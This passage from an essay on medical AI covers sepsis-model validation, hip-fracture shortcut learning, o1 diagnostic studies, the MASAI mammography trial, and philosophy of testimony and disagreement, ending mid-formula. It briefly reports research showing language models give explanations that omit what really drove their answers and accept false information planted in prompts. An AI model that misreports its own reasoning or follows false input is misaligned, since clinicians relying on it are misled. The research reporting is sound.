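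To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which an alert would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases in each.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model distinguished patients with sepsis from other patients best at MetroHealth, but its alerts were right more often in Oregon, where sepsis was over three times as common. The alert thresholds also differed, so a score of 20 would have set off an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites.

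Wong and colleagues suggest several explanations. Sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital is probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops on the ward, and the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs were specialist centres with more complicated patients. Laboratory routines also mattered because the model gives no dependable score in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases from the test in Michigan. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, so the results do not show how it would perform in a hospital that installed it without adjusting it.

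### Shortcuts, weak subgroups and updates

Medical systems can also learn shortcuts, like the classifier that used snow to distinguish huskies from wolves. In 2019 a team led by Badgeley published a study of networks trained to find hip fractures, using 17,587 pelvic X-rays. According to the surgeon Parisien's summary of the results, the fracture network reached an AUC of 0.78 from the image alone. But networks could also identify the scanner model perfectly from the image, and could often detect whether someone had marked the X-ray order as a priority. When the researchers balanced the test set for such features of patients and hospital procedure, the AUC for fractures fell to 0.52, close to chance.

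Before this test, the network might have looked reliable at any hospital where patients with suspected fractures went to a particular scanner. An external validation can therefore miss a shortcut if the second hospital follows the same practices as the first. Some of the balanced features, such as the patient's age, are real risk factors for fracture, so using them is not always a mistake. But a doctor who already takes age into account and treats the network's answer as new evidence from the image will count age twice.

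A system can have good average accuracy and still work badly for one group of patients. If it is right for 95 per cent of 900 patients and 60 per cent of another 100, its overall accuracy is 91.5 per cent. Wong and colleagues looked for such groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences in performance beyond those explained by the groups' different rates of sepsis. Their check could only be rough for small groups. At MetroHealth, for example, only 30 of the visits with sepsis involved Asian patients.

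A language model may be weak on a particular type of question. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, on prenatal diagnosis, compared several models with doctors on a single examination. The models did at least as well as the doctors on factual recall, but on questions that described a patient and asked for a judgement, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. A doctor who had tested a model on facts she knew would have overestimated the quality of its advice about her patients.

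When an AI system is updated after a trial, a hospital that buys the later version has to judge how much of the trial's evidence still applies. The mammography trial MASAI, for example, tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). Women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026.

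### Where the right answers come from

Someone has to decide what the right answers are before anyone can count a system's mistakes. For many image classifiers, experts decide by labelling the images, so the system's score measures its agreement with those experts. If they overlook a certain kind of tumour, the system's correct detections of it are counted as false alarms and its misses as correct answers. Using several experts reduces individual errors but not the errors they share. A biopsy is better evidence, but doctors usually take one only when something looks suspicious, so the cases that nobody suspected remain unconfirmed.

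The Epic study used a computer rule to label patients as having sepsis. A patient met the rule if he had signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection, and an infection counted as suspected if staff had taken a culture, such as a blood sample to test for bacteria, and given antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would therefore not count as a missed case. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the rule requires, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, but they consider a large effect unlikely because recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version.

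### What each kind of evidence can justify

The table starts with the evidence that gives the least support for claims about patients. Local monitoring comes last because it and trials are used to answer different questions, not because it is stronger evidence.

| Evidence | What it can justify believing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, a fixed set of test cases | The system does well on cases of this kind | How it does with ordinary patients |
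| External validation | It is about this accurate in places like those tested | Whether using it helps anyone |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Using it in this way helped, or did no worse than usual care | Other settings and later versions |
| Local monitoring | It is still about this accurate here | Whether patients benefit, and how it does in rare cases |

Language models now commonly score high on benchmarks. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that models correctly answer nearly all the medical exam questions in MedQA. They point out that a model could do this by reasoning or by exploiting patterns in its training data, and that the difference matters when a patient's case is unfamiliar.

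### o1-preview and the emergency cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) went beyond examination questions and tested OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, on 143 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78 per cent of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52 per cent. On five cases about treatment and further management, its median score was 89 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for doctors using their normal resources in an earlier study.

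Some of the journal's cases might have been in the model's training data. The model's accuracy was 79.8 per cent on cases from before that data ended and 73.5 per cent on later ones. This difference could be due to chance, so memorisation probably does not explain most of the result. The choice of cases is a harder problem, because the journal publishes unusual ones. A model that readily suggests rare diseases could do well on them and still lead to many unnecessary tests in a general practice, where most patients have common conditions.

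The researchers also used the records of 76 real emergency patients, this time with the full o1 model. The model and two experienced hospital doctors read the same notes from three stages of each patient's visit and listed possible diagnoses. The table gives the share of cases in which the list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
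| Arrival, seen by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At arrival, the model was right about 51 patients, and the two doctors about 42 and 38. This is better evidence than a set of teaching cases, because the notes were as incomplete and untidy as hospital notes usually are. But the researchers sampled only patients whom the hospital admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). The figures therefore do not show how well the model would do with a patient who went home the same day after their chest pain turned out to be harmless.

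Two doctors set the right answers by reading each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and agreeing on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing which came from the model. Their quality scores matched only 54 per cent of the time before they discussed the differences. Since they could rarely guess who had written a list, their disagreement probably did not favour the model, but it does make the exact percentages less certain.

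In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the researchers did not analyse where the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among older patients or people who do not speak English, for example, and the researchers could hardly have detected such a pattern with 76 patients. A doctor can reasonably conclude that o1 is worth consulting for a second list of possible diagnoses for a patient like these. The study did not measure how often the model's advice would improve the patient's outcome, and its authors call for trials that would.

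Newer models' results still depend on the task. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. Models built for reasoning did best, but models were consistently weakest at listing possible diagnoses and did better at naming the final one. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a comparison of 95 models on 87 tasks from real clinical data, in which even the strongest were unreliable on tasks that resembled everyday documentation. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports Microsoft's October 2026 claim that its new diagnostic tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The claim is the company's own, and it concerns cases where one would expect generalists to struggle most.

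### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial offers stronger evidence because it tested radiologists' use of the software with real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

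The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. The trial aimed to show that AI support was not much worse than standard reading, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 per cent higher. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI support therefore met that standard, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers, contrary to AusDoc's headline.

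The rise in sensitivity with AI support was statistically significant, but the fall in interval cancers was not. In this trial, sensitivity was the share of all known cancers that screening had found, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. The rates imply roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening. Screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than standard reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Some of the women with these extra cancers will have benefited from earlier treatment. Others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them, but their number cannot yet be determined from the trial.

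Even so, a Swedish screening service has good reason to believe that it can use this version of the software in this way to greatly reduce radiologists' reading without missing many more cancers. The trial provides much less support for trusting any particular mark the software makes on a mammogram, because it tested a procedure in which a radiologist looked at every image and could disregard the software.

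### Counting at the hospital

A hospital can learn how reliable the system is for its own patients only by comparing the system's answers with what later happened to them. Wong and colleagues recommend such local testing for the Epic model. By their figures, about one in four patients who set off an alert in Oregon had sepsis, compared with about one in eight in Michigan. A doctor who knows the figure for her own hospital could start from it and then adjust for the patient in front of her. For example, she could give less weight to a low score in someone who has been on the ward for a week, since the model probably predicts sepsis less well in such patients.

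A hospital's own counts can be too small to show whether a model is reliable. Suppose a hospital gets 200 alerts a month, of which 50 are usually right. If only 40 are right one month, the drop could easily be chance, and it would take several more months to be confident that the model had got worse. If 10 of the 200 monthly alerts concern patients on dialysis, collecting even 120 such cases takes a year, and an update may have replaced the model by then.

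## Is an AI's answer like an instrument reading or a colleague's opinion?

Doctors seldom have figures on how often their colleagues are right. If the CT doctor phoned a radiologist about the spot in the left lung, she would probably believe his answer without asking for his error rate. But she would expect the laboratory to test a new blood analyser on samples with known values before anyone relied on it. AI systems resemble both. An image classifier processes scans automatically, much as an analyser processes blood, but its output reads like a radiologist's conclusion. A language model also answers follow-up questions, as a colleague would. The comparison the doctor adopts affects what evidence she needs before believing an answer and how strongly she should believe it.

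### Believing an expert without the expert's evidence

In philosophy, testimony means learning something because someone told you, whether in court or in ordinary life. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that it can be rational to believe an expert without having any of the expert's evidence. He believed in relativity physics himself, although he could not follow the mathematics and thought he might never be able to.

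Hardwig's formula is that B has good reasons to believe something if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. The CT doctor knows that the radiologist has spent years studying lungs. If he tells her the spot is a nodule, she has a reason to believe him even though she still sees a vessel. If beliefs like hers were irrational, Hardwig argues, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, because each person could check a smaller share of it.

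A chain of such appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors. The physicists measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they wanted, and many of them did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Someone had done the work for each step, though no one had all the evidence.

With an image classifier, the doctor has reasons to believe the developers, and the developers have evidence that the software is usually right, but no person has examined this spot and found reasons to call it a nodule. Unless the software itself has reasons, Hardwig's formula does not apply to its flag. The doctor relies on people's testimony about how accurate the software is, and then treats the flag as evidence, as she would a potassium value.

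Hardwig would say that this makes the flag quite different from the radiologist's word. He thinks the doctor's reasons for believing the radiologist are evidence that the radiologist knows what he is talking about, but not that the spot is a nodule. Learning that he has evidence therefore does not strengthen the case for a nodule. Critics reply that a good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim is itself evidence for the claim. For clinical purposes the critics seem right, because the radiologist's opinion should, like other evidence, make the doctor think a nodule more likely.

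### Does the hearer need evidence about the speaker?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses why a hearer should believe a speaker, given that speakers can lie, make mistakes and express themselves badly. Reductionists hold that she needs independent evidence, such as past experience with this speaker or similar ones. Non-reductionists hold that she may believe him unless she has a reason not to. Tyler Burge, a prominent non-reductionist, argues that people are entitled to accept anything intelligible presented to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons against it.

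Freedman (2014), in *Testimony and Epistemic Risk*, favours reductionism and argues that how much evidence a hearer needs depends on how much she risks by believing. On this view, the CT doctor can take a porter's word for which room the scanner is in, but she needs evidence about a speaker before she accepts his word that a dose is safe.

The dispute makes little practical difference when a doctor relies on a radiologist. Even if the doctor needs evidence that radiologists are reliable, she has plenty, because they pass examinations, work under supervision for years, and have colleagues who would notice if they were often wrong.

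Burge thinks we may believe intelligible statements by default because they normally come from a rational source. A language model's answers are intelligible and presented as true, so his principle seems to entitle a doctor to believe them. But a system trained to predict text can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. A defender of Burge could say that the default covers only speakers who understand what they assert, or that anyone who knows how such models work already has a stronger reason not to believe them without further evidence. Either way, the doctor needs evidence that the model is reliable on questions like hers.

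### Giving one's word

Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. According to this position, known as the assurance view, both sides have overlooked this.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, explains the difference with the example of a man who needs to know the time and is told by a woman that it is noon. She has no cause for complaint if he doubts her because he saw her bang her watch against a lamp post, but he slights her if he simply gives her word no weight. He would not slight her by ignoring the same remark if he had overheard her making it to someone else. Hinchman concludes that telling someone something invites them to trust the speaker, and that a hearer who accepts the invitation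 gains a right to believe that does not rest on evidence of the speaker's reliability. The hearer can also demand that the speaker give a reason if someone challenges the claim.

A speaker can also withdraw the invitation to trust. In Hinchman's example, someone corrects a mistake about the history of a paradox, adds "don't take my word for it", and names a book to check. The speaker still asserts the correction, but no longer takes responsibility for the listener's belief. Some AI products come close to this. If a company attaches citations to every answer from its language model and displays a notice in which it asks clinicians to verify the answers, it has declined the responsibility that would give a doctor Hinchman's special kind of reason to believe them.

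Medical records pose a problem for the assurance view. A surgeon may read a radiologist's report two years after he wrote it for a different doctor. On a strict reading of that view, she has only overheard him, but she seems no less justified in believing him than the doctor he sent it to. Hinchman could reply that a report addresses anyone who later treats the patient, just as a journal article addresses the journal's readers. That is plausible, but it makes the relationship between speaker and hearer so thin that it is hard to see how it could justify the surgeon's belief. She is probably relying on what she knows about radiologists and their reports.

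Ernest Sosa takes nearly the opposite view. He treats learning from other people as learning from an instrument, which is language. The doctor cannot see what the radiologist thinks and has to depend on the radiologist's words to indicate it. According to Sosa, people may trust their senses without first having a reason to, but they need a rational basis for trusting an instrument. They get this basis by using the instrument, because each success supports relying on it again.

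A fuel gauge can earn trust in this way, because a driver will soon run out of petrol if it reads too high. The CT doctor might see 500 flags without learning which were right. By then she would be used to the software and might feel confident in it, but she would have almost none of the evidence that Sosa requires.

One objection to Sosa is that reliability cannot fully explain why we are justified in believing what people tell us, because we can take attitudes towards people that make no sense towards instruments. A doctor can reasonably resent a colleague who misled her, but not an inaccurate thermometer. But it may be appropriate to resent a person without his word being any more likely to be true. We have to look at the differences between people and machines one at a time to find out whether they affect what a doctor should believe.

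### Four sources on one patient

Suppose four sources bear on whether the man with the cough has lung cancer. A laboratory analyser measures a protein in his blood that some lung tumours release. A radiologist reads the CT scan. The image classifier draws its box around the spot. A language model receives the scan and the man's history and writes two paragraphs about what the spot probably is.

| | Laboratory analyser | Radiologist | Image classifier | Language model |
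|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known error rate | Yes, from regular control samples | Seldom for an individual | For the scans in its tests | Seldom for this exact kind of question |
| Stated confidence | A known margin of error | "Probably a nodule" | Often a score | Phrases such as "most likely" |
| Gives its word | No | Yes, in a signed report | No | Only in form |
| Answers questions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
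| Notices the unusual case | Only problems its makers anticipated | Often | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Shares errors with other users | Yes, with the same test elsewhere | Partly, through common training | Yes, with the same version elsewhere | Largely, though answers vary |
| Stands to lose by being wrong | No, but the maker does | Yes | No, but the maker does | No, but the maker does |

Knowing a source's error rate directly adds to a doctor's justification for trusting it. Doctors often know less about a radiologist's error rate than about a machine's. The CT doctor may have read a published test of the classifier, but she has probably never seen her radiologist colleague's figures. A language model has no single error rate that would help her, because it answers questions on many subjects and may be excellent on drug doses but poor on lung scans.

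Stated confidence adds justification only if it is well calibrated. A radiologist who says "I'm not sure about this one" helps the doctor if he is wrong more often when he says it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI systems lack the signs by which people recognise failure in human experts, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is a fair description of a system that draws a box on a scan. It fits language models less well, because they often produce phrases like "I may be mistaken". The doctor cannot judge from how such phrases sound whether they appear more often when the answer is wrong, but this can be measured.

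Vouching for a claim mostly lets others hold the speaker responsible if it is wrong. Suppose two radiologists are right equally often. One signs a report that a spot is a nodule, while the other tells the doctor in the corridor that it looks like one but asks her not to quote him. If she knows that both looked with equal care, the patient is equally likely to have a nodule in either case. But with the signed report she has someone to hold to account, and if a surgeon later challenges her, she can refer the question to the radiologist who signed it.

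People tend to look more carefully before they sign something, so a signature is also evidence of care. Some philosophers think giving one's word has force only because the speaker stakes her reputation on being right, which gives the hearer evidence. A defender of the assurance view would reply that being entitled to believe someone is not a matter of probabilities. That may be true between friends, but whether to do a biopsy depends on how likely the man is to have cancer.

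Answering questions about an opinion can make it better justified, because the questions may expose mistakes. The doctor might ask whether the radiologist knew that the man had pneumonia in the same place last winter, and the radiologist might change his mind. Hardwig warns that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, since she would need an expert's knowledge to judge the answers. A family doctor questioning a language model about a rare lung tumour has the same problem.

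A clinician clearly has more reason to believe an answer if its source can notice an unusual case. If someone had filed a woman's scan under the man's name, a radiologist would probably notice that the body was a woman's, but a nodule classifier would look for nodules as usual. Instruments have this weakness too. High doses of the vitamin biotin can distort some blood tests, and an analyser will still print a precise number unless its makers have built in a check.

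Agreement between two answers is weaker evidence when they share the same errors, though the first answer is as reliable as before. Suppose a spot on a scan has a 10 per cent chance of being a nodule, and a reader flags 90 per cent of nodules and 10 per cent of other spots. One flag raises the chance to 50 per cent. If a second reader with the same accuracy also flags the spot, and makes mistakes independently of the first, the chance rises to 90 per cent. If the first reader is software and a second hospital runs the same version on the same scan, it will get the same answer, and the chance stays at 50 per cent. Agreement between two radiologists puts the chance somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent, because people with similar training make some of the same mistakes. Agreement between two runs of one language model also falls in that range, but a doctor who sees two differently worded answers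 may easily mistake them for independent opinions.

A clinician has more justification for believing a source that stands to lose by being wrong only if that risk makes the source more careful, which it does not always do. A radiologist sued over a missed cancer might start to report ordinary vessels as nodules and become less accurate. Software has nothing to lose, but the company that sells it does, so it may test the software more thoroughly.

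So a radiologist can give a doctor better reason to believe a finding than software can, mainly because he can answer questions and notice unusual cases. His signature and reputation help the doctor decide what to believe only to the extent that they make him more accurate.

### Reliance and trust

Many people would say that the doctor trusts the radiologist but only relies on the analyser. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argued in 2020 that clinicians can rely on medical AI, like the analyser, but cannot trust it. Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022), in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, summarise this kind of position as the view that trust depends on recognising another's good will towards oneself, which only something with a will can have. Hatherley worried that if patients had to rely on AI, there would be less trust between them and their clinicians.

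There are three main replies. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define trust in a medical AI without reference to good will, as relying on it with little monitoring of whatever makes it trustworthy, which a doctor can do. Georg Starke and colleagues argue that AI systems carry the intentions of the people who design them, so it makes sense to ask about intentions as well as reliability and competence. Philip Nickel describes a three-party relationship in which clinicians give an AI system discretion over a medical question, and its developers take on commitments by inviting clinicians to do so.

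Much of this dispute is about what the word "trust" should mean. Hatherley can accept that doctors use software without monitoring it, and Ferrario and colleagues do not claim that software has good will. The disagreement with Nickel is more substantive, because he thinks a company that invites trust owes clinicians more than a working product. His view resembles Hinchman's account of telling, except that the invitation comes from the developers and concerns the whole system rather than a single answer about the spot in one man's lung.

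None of the definitions establishes when it is reasonable to stop monitoring. On Ferrario and colleagues' account, a doctor who never checks an inaccurate sepsis score trusts it fully, but she should not. To know whether her trust is well placed, she needs the same evidence of the score's accuracy that she would need to rely on it.

Hallowell and colleagues interviewed 20 people, mostly clinical geneticists and data scientists, who worked with or supported software that recognises rare diseases from photographs of faces. The interviewees used the word "trust" for both people and software. They said patients would have to trust the clinicians who used the software, and clinicians would have to trust its developers. They also spoke of trusting the software itself, and suggested it would seem more trustworthy if the user could vouch for its accuracy. Most of the interviewees belonged to one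 research consortium, so the interviews are better evidence of what people mean by trust than of how much clinicians trust AI.

The same article criticises an earlier survey that treated willingness to follow a risk calculator as a measure of trust. The survey asked doctors about a hypothetical patient who might have a blood clot in the lung, and deliberately gave them little other information. A doctor might follow the calculator without trusting it, because she has little else to go on.

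Pozzi thinks the debate has neglected how AI affects the trust between patients and doctors. In Pozzi's opioid case, the score makes the doctor less willing to accept her patient's testimony, whether or not we say that she "trusts" the score.

### A third category

The philosopher Ori Freiman argues that neither instruments nor testimony is a good model for systems that answer in ordinary language. Theories of instruments cover questions such as whether the green light on a phone charger is connected to the battery in the right way and whether the user can see it properly, but they barely address the content of sentences. Theories of testimony usually require a speaker who intends to tell you something, can be held responsible for it, and is someone you could trust. On this view a machine cannot testify, so Elizabeth Fricker classes the automated announcements at railway stations as fake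 testimony.

Freiman therefore proposed a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a non-human source but arrive as statements in ordinary language. Freiman (2024) later introduced the term "AI-testimony" for such outputs and set three conditions for it. The output must state something, no other person may be directly involved in producing or delivering it, and the recipient must experience it as similar to a human's statement.

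Some philosophers consider a new category unnecessary. Christopher Green argues that machines can give testimony, because the beliefs a listener gets from machines and from people can have the same content, draw on the same abilities, and feel the same to her. Freiman replies that this view would erase the distinction between human and non-human agents. He also rejects the idea that a chatbot passes on the collective testimony of everyone whose writing went into its training data, since those people never intended to tell the user anything.

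Freiman's category describes language models well, but it is awkward for medical software in general. The image classifier outputs the words "suspicious nodule". If those words count as ordinary language, a belief based on them is technology-based. If the developers replaced the words with a red dot, the belief would become instrument-based, even though the doctor would have the same evidence. More importantly, the category identifies where a belief came from but not what would justify it, so a doctor who accepts the category still has to ask how accurate the system is.

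*Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) classifies beliefs based on AI output by how the recipient treats that output. One doctor might accept on trust a model's answer that a spot on a scan is a vessel. Another might treat the same answer as a reason to take a second look. The first doctor needs much better evidence of the model's accuracy than the second.

### Do language models give reasons?

The comparison with a colleague is more tempting for language models because they can converse and defend their answers. Recent philosophical work has not settled what difference this makes. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* points out that testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present-day AI systems probably lack, and asks how philosophers should proceed if their concepts were made for people. Lange argues that current AI systems do not provide reasons in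 the way humans do. A doctor can often reconstruct how a colleague reached a view, even without the details, because they share a framework for thinking about patients, but she cannot do this with many opaque systems.

A language model does produce sentences that look like reasons. Suppose it answers that a spot on a scan is probably a vessel because it continues as a tube in the neighbouring images. The doctor can scroll through those images and check. If she sees the tube, she has her own reason to accept the answer, and it no longer matters what drew her attention to it. Pointing the doctor to something she can check is the most useful thing a model's reasons can do, and it works even if the model is often wrong.

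The model might instead write that the protein in the man's blood is rarely raised in early lung cancer. If she has no time to look this up, this reason is another claim she cannot check, and it gives her little independent support for the answer because the same system produced both.

The model's reasons are also evidence, though weak, of how it reached the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Newer models may do better, and people also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking. But the experiment shows that a model can give a sensible explanation for an answer that depended on something else.

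Even an inaccurate account of the process might be useful if the quality of the reasons indicated whether the answer was right. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time. If it gives convincing reasons for 95 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, then an answer with convincing reasons is right about 93 per cent of the time. If it instead gives convincing reasons for 90 per cent of its wrong answers, the figure is about 81 per cent, barely higher than if the doctor had not read the reasons. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so she should not assume the first case without measurements.

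Conversing with a model also carries a risk that using a laboratory analyser does not, because the model may accept false information in the prompt. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Eren Akgün and Akgün, 2026) describes a test of 20 language models with prompts that contained false medical information. The models accepted it 31.7 per cent of the time, and 46.1 per cent of the time when it was written in the formal style of a hospital discharge note. Eren Akgün and Akgün take this to suggest that errors are harder to identify the more an output resembles authoritative medical text. The test measured how models handle false claims in their input, so it is relevant when doctors paste in records. If an old discharge note wrongly states that the man has already had a tumour removed, the model may base its answer on the mistake, whereas a careful colleague might ask why he has no scar.

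### What changes for the clinician

Eren Akgün and Akgün sort a language model's outputs into drafts, reminders, suggestions and claims about evidence, and propose a different check for each. A doctor can review a draft referral letter against the patient's record. For a suggested diagnosis, she should look for independent clinical support, and for a claim that two drugs must never be combined, she needs a source she can trace. Treating the model as a colleague would hide these differences, because when we trust a good colleague on one kind of statement, we tend to trust them on others too.

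Hardwig lists personal grounds on which a layperson may refuse to believe an expert, such as that the expert has an interest in the outcome or is covering for his peers. Such suspicions don't help a doctor judge a classifier's reading of one scan, but she can reasonably have them about the company that published its accuracy figures. She should ask the same questions about the software itself as she would about an analyser, such as whether anyone has tested it on patients like hers and whether the input was good enough.

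Whether she treats the classifier's flag as an instrument reading or a colleague's opinion can also change how likely she should think it is that the patient has cancer. If a radiologist who has seen the patient's history tells her that the patient probably has lung cancer, the radiologist means that it is more likely than not, and has already taken into account that most people with a cough do not have it. The classifier's flag may reflect only the image. In the earlier example, only about 8 per cent of flags were right among patients like this man. A doctor who reads "suspicious nodule" as a colleague's opinion could easily think the chance of cancer is more than 50 per cent.

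With a language model, she has to find out which kind of answer she has received. If she gave it only the scan, she should combine its answer with the man's age, his smoking and how common the disease is among such patients. If she also gave it his history, the answer may already reflect some of these facts, and adding them would count them twice. She can ask the model which facts it used, but its reply may be inaccurate. It is safer to ask what the image shows before entering the history, and then work out herself how much the history should change her view.

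## When the AI and the clinician disagree, who should yield?

The doctor reading the CT scan thinks the spot in the man's left lung is a blood vessel, but the software has labelled it a suspicious nodule. Even if she knows how accurate the software is, she still has to decide whether to drop her own reading, ignore the flag, or settle on something in between. Philosophers have mostly studied such conflicts between people, and they treat disagreement between equals separately from disagreement with someone who knows better.

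### Disagreeing with an equal

Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. In a 2007 example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident in $43 and take $45 about as seriously, because she has no more reason to suspect her friend's arithmetic than her own. Some other philosophers hold that whoever calculated correctly may stick to her answer, since the bill supports only that one. But each friend thinks she calculated correctly, so this view is little help to them in deciding who should yield.

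Christensen does not ask people to yield to absurd answers. If one of two friends splitting a bill says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can be confident that the mistake is not hers. A doctor can reject some AI answers for the same reason, such as when software marks a lung nodule on the scanner table instead of in the patient.

The flag on the left lung is not absurd, so on this approach the doctor has to ask whether the software is her peer. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, point out that it is hard to tell whether even two people are peers. The usual criteria, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, barely make sense for software. Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, calls assistive AI an "epistemic nudge" rather than a peer, a superior or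 an inferior. That fits a flag that makes the doctor look at the spot again. But if she still sees a vessel, she needs to know how much the nudge should count. It should count for more if the software is right 90 per cent of the time than if it is right 55 per cent of the time.

To decide who should yield, the clinician needs to know how often she and the AI are each right about spots like this one, and how often they make the same mistakes. She doesn't need to decide whether software is intelligent.

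### Does an authority's word replace one's own evidence?

If the software is clearly better than she is at reading such scans, it may be an epistemic authority for her rather than a peer. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons and not merely add to them, a view called preemptionism. In Arnon Keren's version, which Pozzi and colleagues discuss, an authority who tells you something gives you a reason to believe it and a reason to disregard your other evidence on the question. On this view, a patient who thought his rash was eczema should simply believe a dermatologist who says it is psoriasis.

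The main argument for preemptionism concerns track records, and Lange applies it to AI. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 per cent of scans and the software about 90 per cent. If she always follows the software, she will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Whenever she relies on her own reading instead, she seems to exchange a better guess for a worse one. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* takes a related position, blaming public distrust of experts partly on the ideal of thinking critically for oneself without restriction.

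Lange rejects preemptionism for AI. An authority can lack evidence that the less expert person has, and a user who is impressed by a system's success may wrongly assume that it has already taken her reasons into account. Lange proposes that an AI's output should be one reason among others. In practice, the user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

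- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system. The CT patient might be a child, for instance, when the developers tested the software only on adults.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as the technician's remark that the software mistakes vessels for nodules on images from this scanner.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider. The doctor may know that the man had pneumonia in the same place last winter.

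This checklist is sensible, but it is closer to preemptionism than Lange suggests. If none of the four situations applies, the doctor defers, and seeing a vessel makes no difference to what she believes. If all the evidence counts, her reading should lower the probability of a nodule at least a little, even when the software is better than she is. Lange also thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, though narrow imaging software that has passed rigorous clinical validation can come close.

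Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that high accuracy gives an AI system authority over people or obliges them to rely on it. They argue that genuine expertise involves intellectual abilities that AI systems do not show. A person who successfully makes such a system part of her work can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. This may be a good description of a skilled radiologist who has used the same software for years, but when she and the software disagree, she still has to decide what the hybrid should conclude.

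In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a different critic that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert. The track-record argument does not depend on who is right, because it assumes only that the software is right more often than the doctor. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how often the doctor would be right if she combined the software's reading with her own.

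### The CT case in numbers

Suppose the man's history gives him a 20 per cent chance of lung cancer before anyone reads his scan. The software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent, and the doctor's are both 80 per cent. For simplicity, this example treats the software's flag and the doctor's reading as tests for cancer.

A result's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The software flags 90 per cent of patients with cancer and 10 per cent of the others, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. The doctor reads the scans of 20 per cent of patients with cancer as clear, and of 80 per cent of the others, so her clear reading has a likelihood ratio of ¼. If the two make their mistakes independently, the rule for combining them is

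odds after both results = odds before × likelihood ratio of the AI's result × likelihood ratio of the doctor's result

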